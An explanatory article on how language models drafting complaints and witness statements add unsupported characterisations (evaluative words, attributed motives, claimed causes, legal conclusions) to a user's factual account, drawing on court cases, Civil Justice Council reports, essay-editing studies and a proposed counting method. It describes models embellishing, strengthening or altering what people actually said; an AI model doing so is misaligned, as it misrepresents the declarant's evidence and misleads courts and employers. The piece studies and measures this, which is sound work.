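# Why language models turn factual accounts into characterisations when they draft complaints

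## What is the difference between reporting a fact and characterising it?

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. People use assistants built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, to write complaints, including grievances to employers, claims against landlords and statements for courts. The person types out what happened and the assistant returns a finished document. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* describes a law firm's event in September 2026 at which 40% of an audience of mostly in-house lawyers said claimants' use of AI was significantly increasing the volume of claims their companies received. One panellist added that complaints had become longer and now included issues that would previously have been left out.

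A factual report gives what someone saw, heard, said or did, in terms that a witness could confirm or deny. A characterisation judges, labels or explains the event. It says how bad the event was, why someone did it, what pattern it belongs to or what the law calls it. When a language model drafts a complaint, it may turn a person's report that a manager moved them off a project into a letter about a callous act of discrimination.

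A constructed example makes this concrete. Suppose that a person gives an assistant the following source account, meaning what they told the model in their own words before any drafting:

> On 3 March my manager moved me off the Henderson account. She said they needed someone with more energy. I am 58. Two younger colleagues stayed on it.

The person asks for a formal complaint, and this comes back:

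> On 3 March my manager callously and deliberately removed me from the Henderson account because of my age. She admitted that they needed "someone with more energy". I am 58. Two younger colleagues stayed on the account. This was blatant discrimination and part of an ongoing campaign against me.

The draft keeps the date, the account, the remark and the ages, so a check for wrong dates or invented names would find no errors. But a stranger who read only the draft would believe several things the person never said. These additions fall into six kinds.

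| Kind of characterisation | What it adds | In the draft | What the source account contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative word | A verdict on someone's conduct | "callously", "blatant" | Nothing about the manager's manner |
| Attributed motive | A purpose or state of mind in another person | "deliberately" | The manager's remark, with nothing on what she meant by it |
| Legal conclusion | A category that a court or tribunal applies | "discrimination" | One exact age and two relative ones |
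| Claimed pattern | Other events, or a link between events | "ongoing campaign" | One event on one day |
| Claimed cause | A "because" between two facts | "because of my age" | The age and the move, side by side |
| Loaded verb of speech | A stance towards the words that someone spoke | "admitted" | "said" |

All of these are unsupported characterisations, because the source account neither contains nor entails them. A text entails a claim when the claim must be true if the text is true. For instance, the Henderson account entails that both colleagues are under 58, so a draft could include that without adding anything to the account.

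A single word can characterise in more than one way. "Callously" is a verdict on the manager's conduct, but it is also a claim about her state of mind, since a callous person knows of someone's distress and does not care. "Discrimination" includes a claim about cause, because to discriminate on grounds of age is to treat someone worse because of their age. Moving a colleague off an account is always a deliberate act, but if a complaint says the manager did it "deliberately", most readers will take it to mean that she set out to do harm.

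"Admitted" is the easiest to miss because it replaces a single word. People admit things that are true and count against them, so the verb turns a remark about energy into something close to a confession about age. A colleague in the room could confirm that the manager spoke the words, but hearing them would not be enough to confirm that they were an admission.

"Ongoing campaign" strays furthest from the source account because it implies other incidents. Someone will eventually ask the declarant, the person in whose name the complaint is sent, what else happened, and they will either have no answer or search their memory for one.

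### Where the boundary blurs

All wording involves some interpretation. "Moved me off" is already slanted, and "removed" is slightly harsher. The law of evidence allows for this. Rule 701 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets an ordinary witness give an opinion based on what they perceived if it helps the court, and section 3 of the Civil Evidence Act 1972 does much the same in England. A witness may testify that a car was going fast or that a man seemed drunk, though both are judgements.

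The Henderson account is not neutral either. The person wrote "I am 58" straight after the remark about energy, and people do not usually mention their age for no reason. The hint is theirs. Between leaving it as a hint and writing "blatant discrimination" there is a range of sentences a drafter could choose:

- "She said they needed someone with more energy. I am 58." This leaves the reader to draw the connection, as the person did.
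- "I believe my age was part of the reason." This is an inference, but the sentence marks it as the declarant's belief, and the person could confirm or reject it in a moment.
- "She removed me because of my age." Here the same inference stands as a fact about the manager.
- "She replaced me with someone younger." This reads like a plain factual report, and for that reason it may be the most dangerous of the four. The source account mentions no replacement.

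A statement about feelings, such as "I felt humiliated", is a factual report if the person told the assistant they felt that way, since nobody is better placed to know. It is an invention if the assistant added it without being told.

A complaint must also allege something. A personnel department that receives only the four sentences of the source account may file them as a staffing matter, and a court needs to know which legal wrong the claimant is alleging. Someone who believes they suffered age discrimination should usually say so, and an assistant that refused to write that allegation would serve them badly. The fault in the Henderson draft is that it states the allegation as settled fact, in the person's voice, when the person has not yet made it.

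### What the law does with the difference

American federal courts disregard conclusory statements, which are conclusions with no facts behind them, even at the opening stage of a case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers claimed that the big regional phone companies had agreed not to compete with each other. The Supreme Court found that the subscribers had described companies behaving alike and merely asserted an agreement. It held that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim plausible.

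*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) turned this into a procedure. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom US authorities detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the Attorney General and the director of the FBI had "willfully and maliciously" agreed to his harsh confinement because of his religion, race and national origin. The Court set aside the bare assertions, then asked whether the remaining alleged facts made the claim plausible. Five of the nine justices decided they did not.

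A judge who applied the same procedure to the Henderson draft would disregard "callously", "deliberately", "blatant discrimination" and "ongoing campaign", and probably "because of my age". The rest is close to the source account and might even be a fair start. In *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002), a 53-year-old underwriter complained that his employer had demoted him and given most of his work to a man of 32, and that the chief executive had spoken of wanting to "energize" the department. A unanimous Supreme Court let the case go ahead, citing the events, dates and ages in the complaint, and *Twombly* left that decision standing. The underwriter's complaint was much longer than four sentences, but the Henderson source account already has the kind of details that counted, and none of the draft's additions would have helped.

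The extra words mostly add nothing to a pleading, but they can do harm in evidence, because the declarant vouches for every sentence. English procedure treats the two kinds of document differently. The Civil Justice Council advises on civil justice in England and Wales. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, distinguishes statements of case, which set out a party's claim and usually carry a lawyer's signature, from witness statements, which should be in the witness's words. A rule for all the civil courts calls for the witness's own words where practicable. Practice Direction 57AC, which governs trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, is stricter. It aims to keep lawyers from asking the witness leading questions, and where a lawyer drafts the statement, the content should not "go beyond" the record of what the witness told them.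 All six kinds of addition in the Henderson draft go beyond that record.

These rules were developed with lawyers in mind. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) recounts *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), in which Mr Justice Briggs found that a witness statement full of argument and commentary was to that extent an abuse, and that those parts should be removed. In *R v Gibson* (2026), the case in the article's title, a chatbot wrote the statement instead of a lawyer. A police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal remarked that the result drew on the interview but read very much as rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had recognised this and relied on only a few facts from the interview: that the offender wore a balaclava,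 and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. *Gibson* illustrates how a careful judge strips such a text back to its factual reports, but it isn't evidence that a model adds rhetoric unasked, because the officer asked for it.

A New South Wales Supreme Court practice note of January 2025, summarised in QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial*, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" a witness's evidence. The document must include a statement that generative AI was not used in these ways. The state's civil procedure rules now contain the same requirements. Changing a witness's "said" to "admitted" both rephrases and strengthens the evidence, while changing "she said" to "she may have suggested" dilutes it.

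An English judge faced this problem in *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a dispute between two brothers over their father's funeral in which neither had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their witness statements that a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT, had helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. They claimed that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words in their first drafts. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes the central passage of the judgment, in which Judge Klein saw no good reason for using ChatGPT, could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and approached their evidence cautiously, partly for that reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) calls the reduced weight given to their evidence "somewhat draconian", because nobody seriously suggested that ChatGPT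 had added facts. That objection is reasonable, but the court never received the first drafts, so nobody could compare them with the finished statements.

While *Godwin* was going through the courts, the Civil Justice Council was consulting on a rule, proposed in its interim report, that would require the lawyer responsible for a trial witness statement to declare that AI had not generated the content. The report's list of forbidden effects used the same verbs as the New South Wales wording. Responses to the consultation were divided on the proposal. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the final report came out on 29 October 2026 with 15 recommendations and moved the declaration from the lawyer to the witness of fact, who would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement.

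Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the definitions of generating content, which means producing or modifying it, whether or not anyone intends to, and influencing content, which means affecting its selection, analysis, development or evaluation without writing it. The firm worries that the second definition could cover sensible uses, such as putting raw evidence into chronological order. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* describes a case closer to the Henderson draft, in which an employee asks an assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account, and the assistant strengthens the causal language or introduces inferences. Checking the text for obvious errors would not show whether the assistant had done this.

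Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the council recommended no declaration for lawyers' pleadings and written argument, because a named professional answers for those documents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) says the witness declaration would apply whether or not the party has a lawyer. People without lawyers were outside the council's remit, but a chatbot may be the only help some of them get, and the council called for guidance for them as a matter of urgency. The recommendations are not in force, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules has yet to consider them. Gowling WLG thinks changes could arrive with the April update.

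### How an assistant is made

Nobody intends to build an assistant that embellishes grievances, so if one does, the cause must be its training or how it interprets the request.

Developers first train a base model on an enormous collection of documents to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. If the model receives the opening of a demand letter, it will continue in the same style. It has no particular tendency to follow instructions, so it may respond to a request for a complaint with more text like that found around such requests online.

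Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example requests paired with good answers until it responds to a request by carrying it out. In preference optimisation, people or other models then pick the better of several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Often the developer first uses those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which make it possible in principle to see at which stage a habit appears.

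Each possible cause acts at a different point in this process. No published study appears to have measured the drift in complaints directly or tested the causes against one another, so the evidence for each comes mostly from related tasks. One is the genre prior, the model's learned expectation of how a given kind of document is usually worded. If the complaints and demand letters in its training text often use words like "blatant" and "deliberately", its own complaints will tend to use them too. Another is preference optimisation, which would push drafts the same way if the people or models comparing them tend to pick the more forceful one. The third is intent inference, the model's guess at what the user wants beyond what they asked for. Someone who asks for a complaint presumably wants to win, so the model writes as an advocate would.

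## How often does it happen, and how is it measured?

No direct count of unsupported characterisations in AI-drafted complaints appears to exist, partly because counting them requires both the source account and the draft, and most collections of complaints hold only the draft. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, analyses more than 1.1 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The bureau's database holds the complaints as they arrived, but not what people may have typed into a chatbot first.

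Researchers who generate complaints from known facts have scored them for qualities other than characterisation. Murphy, in *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, had five OpenAI models write 1,500 civil complaints from short invented descriptions of housing, custody and negligence disputes. Murphy checked whether the complaints stated enough facts for each part of the legal claim, and whether the cases they cited were real and relevant. Murphy did not compare the complaints with the descriptions, which would have shown what the models added.

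*LegalMidm* (2026), which presents a Korean legal model, scores complaints from 1 to 10 on factual clarity, legal foundation, structure and completeness. Factual clarity means that the facts are clear and don't contradict each other, so a draft with an invented campaign could get full marks for it. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), legal experts reviewed the legal rules, damages and remedies in complaint letters that a model had written from video clips. *Ready Jurist One* (2025) may be the best material for a direct count. In it, a simulated client must keep to a fixed set of facts while a model drafts the complaint.

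The closest figures from real complaints come from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which mainly examined whether a complainant's writing style affects the remedy they receive. Priest told models to rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles while preserving every fact. The styles varied by apparent age, region, education and social status. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, then compared all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals and flagged changes that could reasonably alter the remedy. When weighted to match the wider set of complaints, the share of rewrites flagged was 3.3% for Claude and 11.7% for GPT-5.2. Most of the changes were to amounts, certainty, responsibility, and events or entities.

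Changes to certainty and responsibility are close to the drift in the Henderson draft. But GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrote the rewrites in this check from finished complaints, with instructions to keep the facts. An assistant that turns rough notes into a letter has more freedom and often no such instructions. The two checkers also counted only changes that might affect the remedy, so an added "callously" could have gone uncounted. These percentages therefore aren't a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary drafting, which may well be higher.

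### Evidence from student essays

The most detailed controlled evidence on how models alter a person's writing comes from essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars and revised it after feedback from an expert. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's feedback. They asked each model for five kinds of edit: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar correction, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion. They could then compare each model's changes with the student's own revisions.

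The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech, and of emotional words, by less than 5%. The models' general revisions used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns than the first drafts. Even in the minimal edits, adjectives rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%. The general revisions also used 37–54% more positive emotional words and 24–38% more negative ones. The paper's introduction describes the increase in emotional wording as "roughly doubling", which is more than those figures support.

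The prompt for the "minimal" edits, shown in the appendix, asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which most people would not call a minimal edit. When the prompt asked only for grammar edits, the models changed far less. The researchers measured how far each essay moved in meaning by converting the texts into lists of numbers that represent their content. For Gemini and GPT-5-mini, the shift was about 0.04 and 0.05 in one set of grammar edits, and between 0.24 and 0.35 in the "minimal" edits.

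Some of the grammar edits still changed what the writer had claimed. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps". In a witness statement, the same deletion would turn a tentative belief into an assertion. In a general revision of another essay, GPT-5-mini wrote that "a careful assessment shows" the benefits outweigh the risks. The student had said only that both sides had valid points and that the benefits came out ahead, without claiming to have carried out an assessment.

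A second experiment in the same paper, however, suggests that models don't make all writing more forceful. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it heavily to generate text. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without a model.

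This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edited essays. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged which side each essay took. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who had no model. If that holds for complaints, a person's willingness to sign a draft is weak evidence that it matches their account.

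Judging by the essays, a model drafting a complaint will probably add descriptive and emotional wording that nobody asked for, and more of it than the writer would have added. The loss of pronouns could also matter, because "she told me" identifies who heard a remark and a more impersonal sentence may not.

But an adjective count doesn't show whether the added words were unsupported. "Autonomous", for example, is an adjective that judges no one. An opinion essay also has no source account to check against, and its readers expect opinions. A complaint has a real opponent, and the person asking for it has already taken a side, so the pull towards neutrality on an open question about money may disappear. The essays are good evidence that models change more than a light edit requires, but they don't show how often this happens in complaints, or even in which direction a complaint would drift.

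### What employers and their lawyers report

People who receive complaints say they see the problem often. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a poll of 200 human resources professionals in the UK. In the poll, 60% suspected AI involvement in at least one grievance, and one in three had dealt with a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed an employee had prepared with AI. AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve according to 52%, who cited overly formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context. The law firm's head of employment added that AI often exaggerates how far the employer has breached the employee's rights.

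Other practitioners give similar accounts:

- Raconteur's *genai drafted grievances are clogging up employment tribunals* describes long, polished grievances that often contain inconsistencies, irrelevant arguments and sometimes basic inaccuracies.
- HRMorning's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Workplace Complaints* warns that facts "may be embellished" in some cases.
- Australian employment lawyers complain of factual inaccuracies and invented legal references in TechRepublic's *ChatGPT workplace claims raise concerns in Australia* (2026).
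- Terms.Law's *Before You Send That ChatGPT Demand Letter* (2025) puts factual errors and unsupported assumptions first among seven recurring faults, after a review of "dozens" of letters.

These are impressions, and most come from people who answer complaints for a living or sell help with them. Irwin Mitchell announced in a press release that 60% of businesses have handled AI-generated grievances, but the figure is based on the businesses' suspicions, and nobody confirmed that a model wrote any of the grievances. A manager who takes long, legalistic prose as the sign of a chatbot will conclude that chatbots write long, legalistic prose. Employees also wrote overheated grievances long before 2022, and the poll has no earlier figure for comparison.

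The employer also never sees the account the employee gave the model. If a grievance alleges an ongoing campaign, human resources can investigate whether there was one, but it can't tell whether that claim came from the employee or the model. So even an accurate report that AI-drafted grievances exaggerate wouldn't show where the exaggeration came from.

The practitioners' reports are still useful as a warning about consequences. The Connecticut Employment Law Blog (2025) tells employers to look past formal language to the real allegations, and not to ignore a concern because it sounds too legal. This sensible advice implies that the wording has made it harder for the person who has to act to understand the employee's complaint or take it seriously.

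### The closest established kinds of error

Research on summaries has come closer to describing this problem. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, asked GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, to summarise everyday conversations. Two linguists marked the parts of each summary that the conversation contradicted or did not support. In one conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The researchers called this a circumstantial inference, a plausible conclusion drawn from hints in the text without direct evidence.

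About 38% of the two models' errors were of this kind, compared with only 1% for BART, an older summarising model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. These models are now far out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the category remains useful. The researchers pointed out that speakers leave out what they both already know, so inferring what was left unsaid is often reasonable. They also noted that it matters more if a model infers diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar than if it guesses at a family relationship.

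In the Henderson draft, "because of my age" is a circumstantial inference, since the source account hints at it, but the draft also adds "callously", which nothing in the account suggests and which is therefore not a circumstantial inference.

Two later papers fill some of this gap. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), models answering questions about a set of documents tended not to invent facts or numbers, but they made confident, unsupported claims about speakers' intentions and stated attributed opinions as facts. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has one error category for evaluative words that are absent from the source document and another for the opposite fault, replacing "confirmed" with a weaker verb such as "claims". A fair count for complaints should therefore record whether each change strengthens or weakens the account.

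Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the best recent measurements from legal work in *DLawBench*. They built simulated clients from 461 Chinese and US court cases, had 26 models interview those clients, and asked each model for a legal analysis memo. One score, Fidelity, rates whether the consultation supports the memo's factual claims and inferences. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.940 out of 1, and most other models scored above 0.8. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, scored 0.268.

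These scores suggest that the strongest models can stay close to what a client told them. But a lawyer weighs the client's case in a memo, while a complaint is written in the client's own voice, so different pressures shape the wording. The memos also followed a conversation of up to ten turns, in which the model could ask about anything unclear, whereas someone who pastes in four sentences and asks for a letter may get no questions.

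One of the paper's case studies resembles a complaint that drifts from fact into characterisation. A client in a dispute over personality rights gave short, evasive answers about whether a photo had been masked and where an online report had come from. Kimi-K2.6's memo treated the report as fabricated and the photo as identifiable instead of leaving these points open, which made a stronger case than the client had given it.

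A support score measures whether a draft is faithful to the source account, so it can miss errors in the account itself. In another case, a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages and did not test it. The memo still received a perfect Fidelity score of 1.000. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a serious failure of legal reasoning, but a count of unsupported characterisations would not include it, because the theory came from the client.

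### A way to count

A direct measurement would not need new technology. Someone could do it on paper, with a set of source accounts and the drafts that a model produced from them:

1. Keep the complete source account, including anything the person added in answer to the model's questions.
2. Split the draft into claims, each being the smallest statement that could be true or false by itself.
3. For each claim, find the words in the source account that state or entail it. If there are none, the claim is unsupported. Note whether the account at least hints at it.
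4. Give each unsupported characterisation one label from the six kinds set out earlier, such as attributed motive or claimed pattern.
5. Divide the number of unsupported characterisations by the number of words in the draft, and multiply by 100.

The Henderson draft is 49 words long and splits into eleven claims.

| Claim in the draft | In the source account? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager removed me from the Henderson account on 3 March | Yes | – |
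| She did it callously | No | Evaluative word |
| She did it deliberately | No | Attributed motive |
| She did it because of my age | Hinted | Claimed cause |
| She spoke of needing someone with more energy | Yes | – |
| Her remark was an admission | No | Loaded verb of speech |
| I am 58 | Yes | – |
| Two younger colleagues stayed on the account | Yes | – |
| It was discrimination | Hinted | Legal conclusion |
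| The discrimination was blatant | No | Evaluative word |
| It was part of an ongoing campaign against me | No | Claimed pattern |

Seven of the eleven claims are unsupported characterisations, which gives a rate of 14.3 per 100 words. The example was written to include every kind of addition in a short text, so this rate shows how the calculation works and does not estimate how often real assistants make such additions.

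The result depends on coding choices that a researcher should fix in advance. A coder who treats "blatant discrimination" as a single claim would find six additions and a rate of 12.2. If the coder also took "deliberately" literally and did not count it as an addition, the rate would fall to 10.2. The table also leaves out the quotation marks that the draft puts around "someone with more energy". They present the phrase as the manager's exact words, but the person reported only the gist. This is an unsupported factual claim, not a characterisation, so it belongs in a separate tally, but it could matter more than "callously" in a dispute about what the manager said.

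A rate per 100 words makes short and long drafts comparable, but padding lowers it. If the same seven additions appeared in a 400-word letter, the rate would drop to under 2, and the declarant would still have to answer for all seven. Reports should therefore give the total beside the rate, along with the number of claims that the declarant only hinted at in the account. The Henderson draft has two of those, and the declarant might well confirm both if asked. The other five additions have no basis in the account.

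A useful study would also need to compare the model's drafts with complaints written by people, such as friends or solicitors, from the same accounts. People would add characterisations too, so the study should measure how much more or less the model adds. It should also collect several drafts for each account, since a model can produce a different one each time. Abdulhai and colleagues used student revisions as this kind of human baseline.

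A version of this method already exists for police video. Mustafa and Husain's *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested systems that list the events in footage from officers' body-worn cameras. Each event has a start and end time, so a checker can see whether that part of the recording supports it. In a pilot set of 27 recordings, 13.6% of the events the leading system listed were unsupported. Checking complaints this way would require linking each claim in the draft to the words in the source account it is based on.

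### Word lists and model judges

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use word lists instead. Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotional language with a dictionary that links words to emotions such as anger and trust. Word lists are fast and consistent, and they work well enough to detect that a thousand drafts are more heated than a thousand source accounts.

Word counts are much worse at finding unsupported claims. An adjective count on the Henderson draft would pick up "blatant" and "ongoing", two of the seven additions. It would miss "callously" and "deliberately", which are adverbs, and "admitted", which is a verb. A longer list could include all of these, but no list of loaded words would catch "because of my age" or a sentence such as "She replaced me with someone younger", because every word in them is ordinary. Finding these claims requires comparing the draft with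 the source account, which a word count doesn't involve.

Word lists also produce false positives. If a person tells the assistant that a supervisor screamed at them and called them useless, a faithful draft will contain many negative words.

An alternative is to give both texts to another language model and ask it to judge each claim. Results from Priest suggest that testing such a judge only on deliberate edits is not enough. Priest first tested its two judge models on edits that deliberately strengthened or weakened a complaint, for example by adding a documented bank error and a dollar loss. The models flagged 99% and 98% of these edits, but on the ordinary rewrites one model flagged more than three times as many as the other.

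They agreed on 84.5% of those rewrites, but both passed most of them as unchanged, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.46 when Priest included the obvious edits. A judge can therefore look reliable on a test set with many easy cases and still do little better than chance on subtle ones, and most unsupported characterisations are subtle.

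Model judges do better when the question is narrow. In DLawBench, a panel of models decided whether a dialogue or memo met specific requirements written by legal experts. The panel agreed with human experts on 95.5% of a sample of 422 decisions, with a kappa of 0.848. That check covered the questions a model asked and the legal issues it addressed, but not the Fidelity score, which is the score closest to this problem. The panel also excluded any judge from the same company as the model under test, and a study of complaints should do the same.

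Human coders are also an imperfect standard. The two linguists who marked up the dialogue summaries had an agreement score of about 67% on which passages were faulty. Those dialogues were casual chat, and coders will probably disagree more about a complaint of age discrimination, especially over claims that the account only hints at.

Researchers can make a model judge more trustworthy in several ways. They can require it to quote the words in the source account that support each claim, so that a person can check them quickly. Two people can code a sample of drafts without seeing the judge's answers, and the study can report agreement separately for each kind of characterisation, since a judge that is good at spotting "callously" may be poor at spotting "admitted". The test set should also contain small planted changes, such as one "said" changed to "admitted" in an otherwise faithful letter.

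## Does the model write this way because complaints in its training text do?

The simplest explanation for a draft like the Henderson letter is that the model is imitating complaints in its training text. A base model's best prediction of the next word depends on the kind of document. A name or a plain verb is likely to follow "Incident log, 3 March, 10.15", while words such as "unacceptable" and "blatant" become more likely after "I am writing to complain in the strongest possible terms". The model learns to use these cues without being told the type of document, because they improve its predictions.

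If an assistant keeps this habit, a request for a formal complaint would work roughly as follows:

1. The request and the source account contain cues to the kind of document, such as the words "formal complaint", a manager and a person's age.
2. The cues make some genres more probable than others.
3. The model produces wording that is usual in the probable genres, fitted to the facts in the account.
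4. Each sentence of the draft becomes a new cue. A letter that already contains "callously" resembles other angry letters, so more words of that kind become likely.

If this is right, "callously" could appear in the draft even if no rater had rewarded such a word and the model had not guessed at what the user wanted.

### The mixture formula

A short formula expresses the same idea:

> P(draft | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(draft | genre)

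The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the products are added up over all the genres. So the probability of a draft depends on how probable each genre is, given the prompt, and on how probable the draft is in each genre.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two genres, and that grievance letters contain 6 characterisations per 100 words while incident logs contain 1. If the prompt makes a grievance letter 90% probable, the expected rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 per 100 words. If the prompt makes it only 20% probable, the expected rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, even if the facts of the dispute are identical.

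The genre probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by how much more common a cue is in one genre than in the other. Suppose the two genres start equally probable and the phrase "formal complaint" is nine times as common in grievance letters as in logs. The odds that the text is a grievance letter become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A cue four times as common in logs would instead give odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

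The 5.5 is an average over many drafts. If each draft is written in one genre, about nine in ten will score near 6 and the tenth near 1, and hardly any will score 5.5. This is another reason to collect several drafts for each account.

A weighted average also cannot exceed its highest component, so in this example even the angriest prompt could not push the expected rate above 6. This limit makes the genre explanation testable against human writing.

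### Where the idea comes from

The formula is adapted from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. In the paper's example, GPT-3 receives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and its most probable next word is "Polish". Biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so a model that has learned this pattern can recognise it in the prompt and continue it.

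Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept, and a genre can be treated as one kind of concept. In their formula, the output depends on the prompt as well as on the concept. The shorter version above leaves out the prompt, but a real letter depends on it, because otherwise the date and the manager's remark could not get from the source account in the prompt into the draft.

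They proved their result for a simplified setting in which a hidden Markov model generates every document. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a word at each step, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. If the concepts differ enough from one another, the weight on each wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the prompt gains examples. They also trained small models on an artificial dataset built this way. The models learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the training documents being generated from concepts.

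People who ask a model to draft a complaint usually give no examples. The proof covers prompts with a lot of evidence about the concept, but a two-line request contains little, so the draft may depend more on which genres were common in the training text.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning and lists several papers that extended it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) present the strongest challenge to this reading in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Their example is a drug trial in which the order of the patients doesn't matter. Given the results so far, a Bayesian forecaster should make the same forecast for the next patient as for the tenth patient after that. Inventing results for the patients in between adds no information, so on average it shouldn't change the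 forecast.

Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this kind of test in certain settings. Their predictions held steady over short generated sequences but drifted over longer ones, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The experiments used simple artificial data, chosen because the right answer was known. The order of sentences in a letter matters, so the result doesn't show how a model settles on a genre. But it is a reason to watch long drafts closely, because if a model's own output can shift its later predictions without adding information, a complaint might become more heated as it goes on.

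*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but points out that the result of Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. That seems fair, and the mixture formula is best treated as a rough account of how a genre could influence a draft.

The theory also assumes a model that fits its training text exactly. That is a reasonable idealisation of a base model, but an assistant has had further training, which could change both the genre it writes in and how it writes in that genre.

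### What the training text contains

The genre explanation holds only if complaints in the training text contain a lot of characterisation. This is plausible but hard to check, because developers say little about their data. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) lists the data sources of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 as undisclosed. It gives a breakdown for Falcon 7B, an older open model: 84% web text, 6% books from Gutenberg, 5% conversations, 3% code from GitHub and 2% technical text. Any letters to landlords are presumably in the web text.

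*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes an open collection of legal text, with about 256 gigabytes of English-language material from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings, contracts, statutes and casebooks. Such a collection would give a model parties' arguments to learn from, but also a great deal of prose by judges and officials. CourtListener, another open source, is weighted even more towards judges and officials. It contains court opinions, US case law, oral arguments, information on judges and financial disclosures, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025).

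Judges write about disputes differently from complainants. A judge will typically write that the plaintiff "claims" or "alleges" something, which attributes the accusation to the person making it. Henderson and colleagues expect offensive epithets in modern legal text to appear mostly in quotations, for a similar reason. Legal training text therefore contains many examples of careful attribution as well as accusation, and a model that treated a complaint as general legal writing might pick up some of that care.

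Demand-letter templates and online complaints would instead push a model towards characterisation. A template has to fit thousands of disputes, so its writer leaves blanks for the facts but writes out the indignation in full. "Your blatant disregard for your obligations" works equally well for a leaking roof and an unpaid invoice. A model trained on many such templates would learn wording that doesn't depend on what happened.

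Filtering could change the balance further. Henderson and colleagues compare the filters used on several well-known training sets. The developers of C4, a large web collection, used a word list to remove toxic content, while GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to separate ordinary web pages from high-quality curated text. An employee's raw account might fail the first filter because it quotes a supervisor's abuse and the second because of its spelling, while a polished template would probably pass both.

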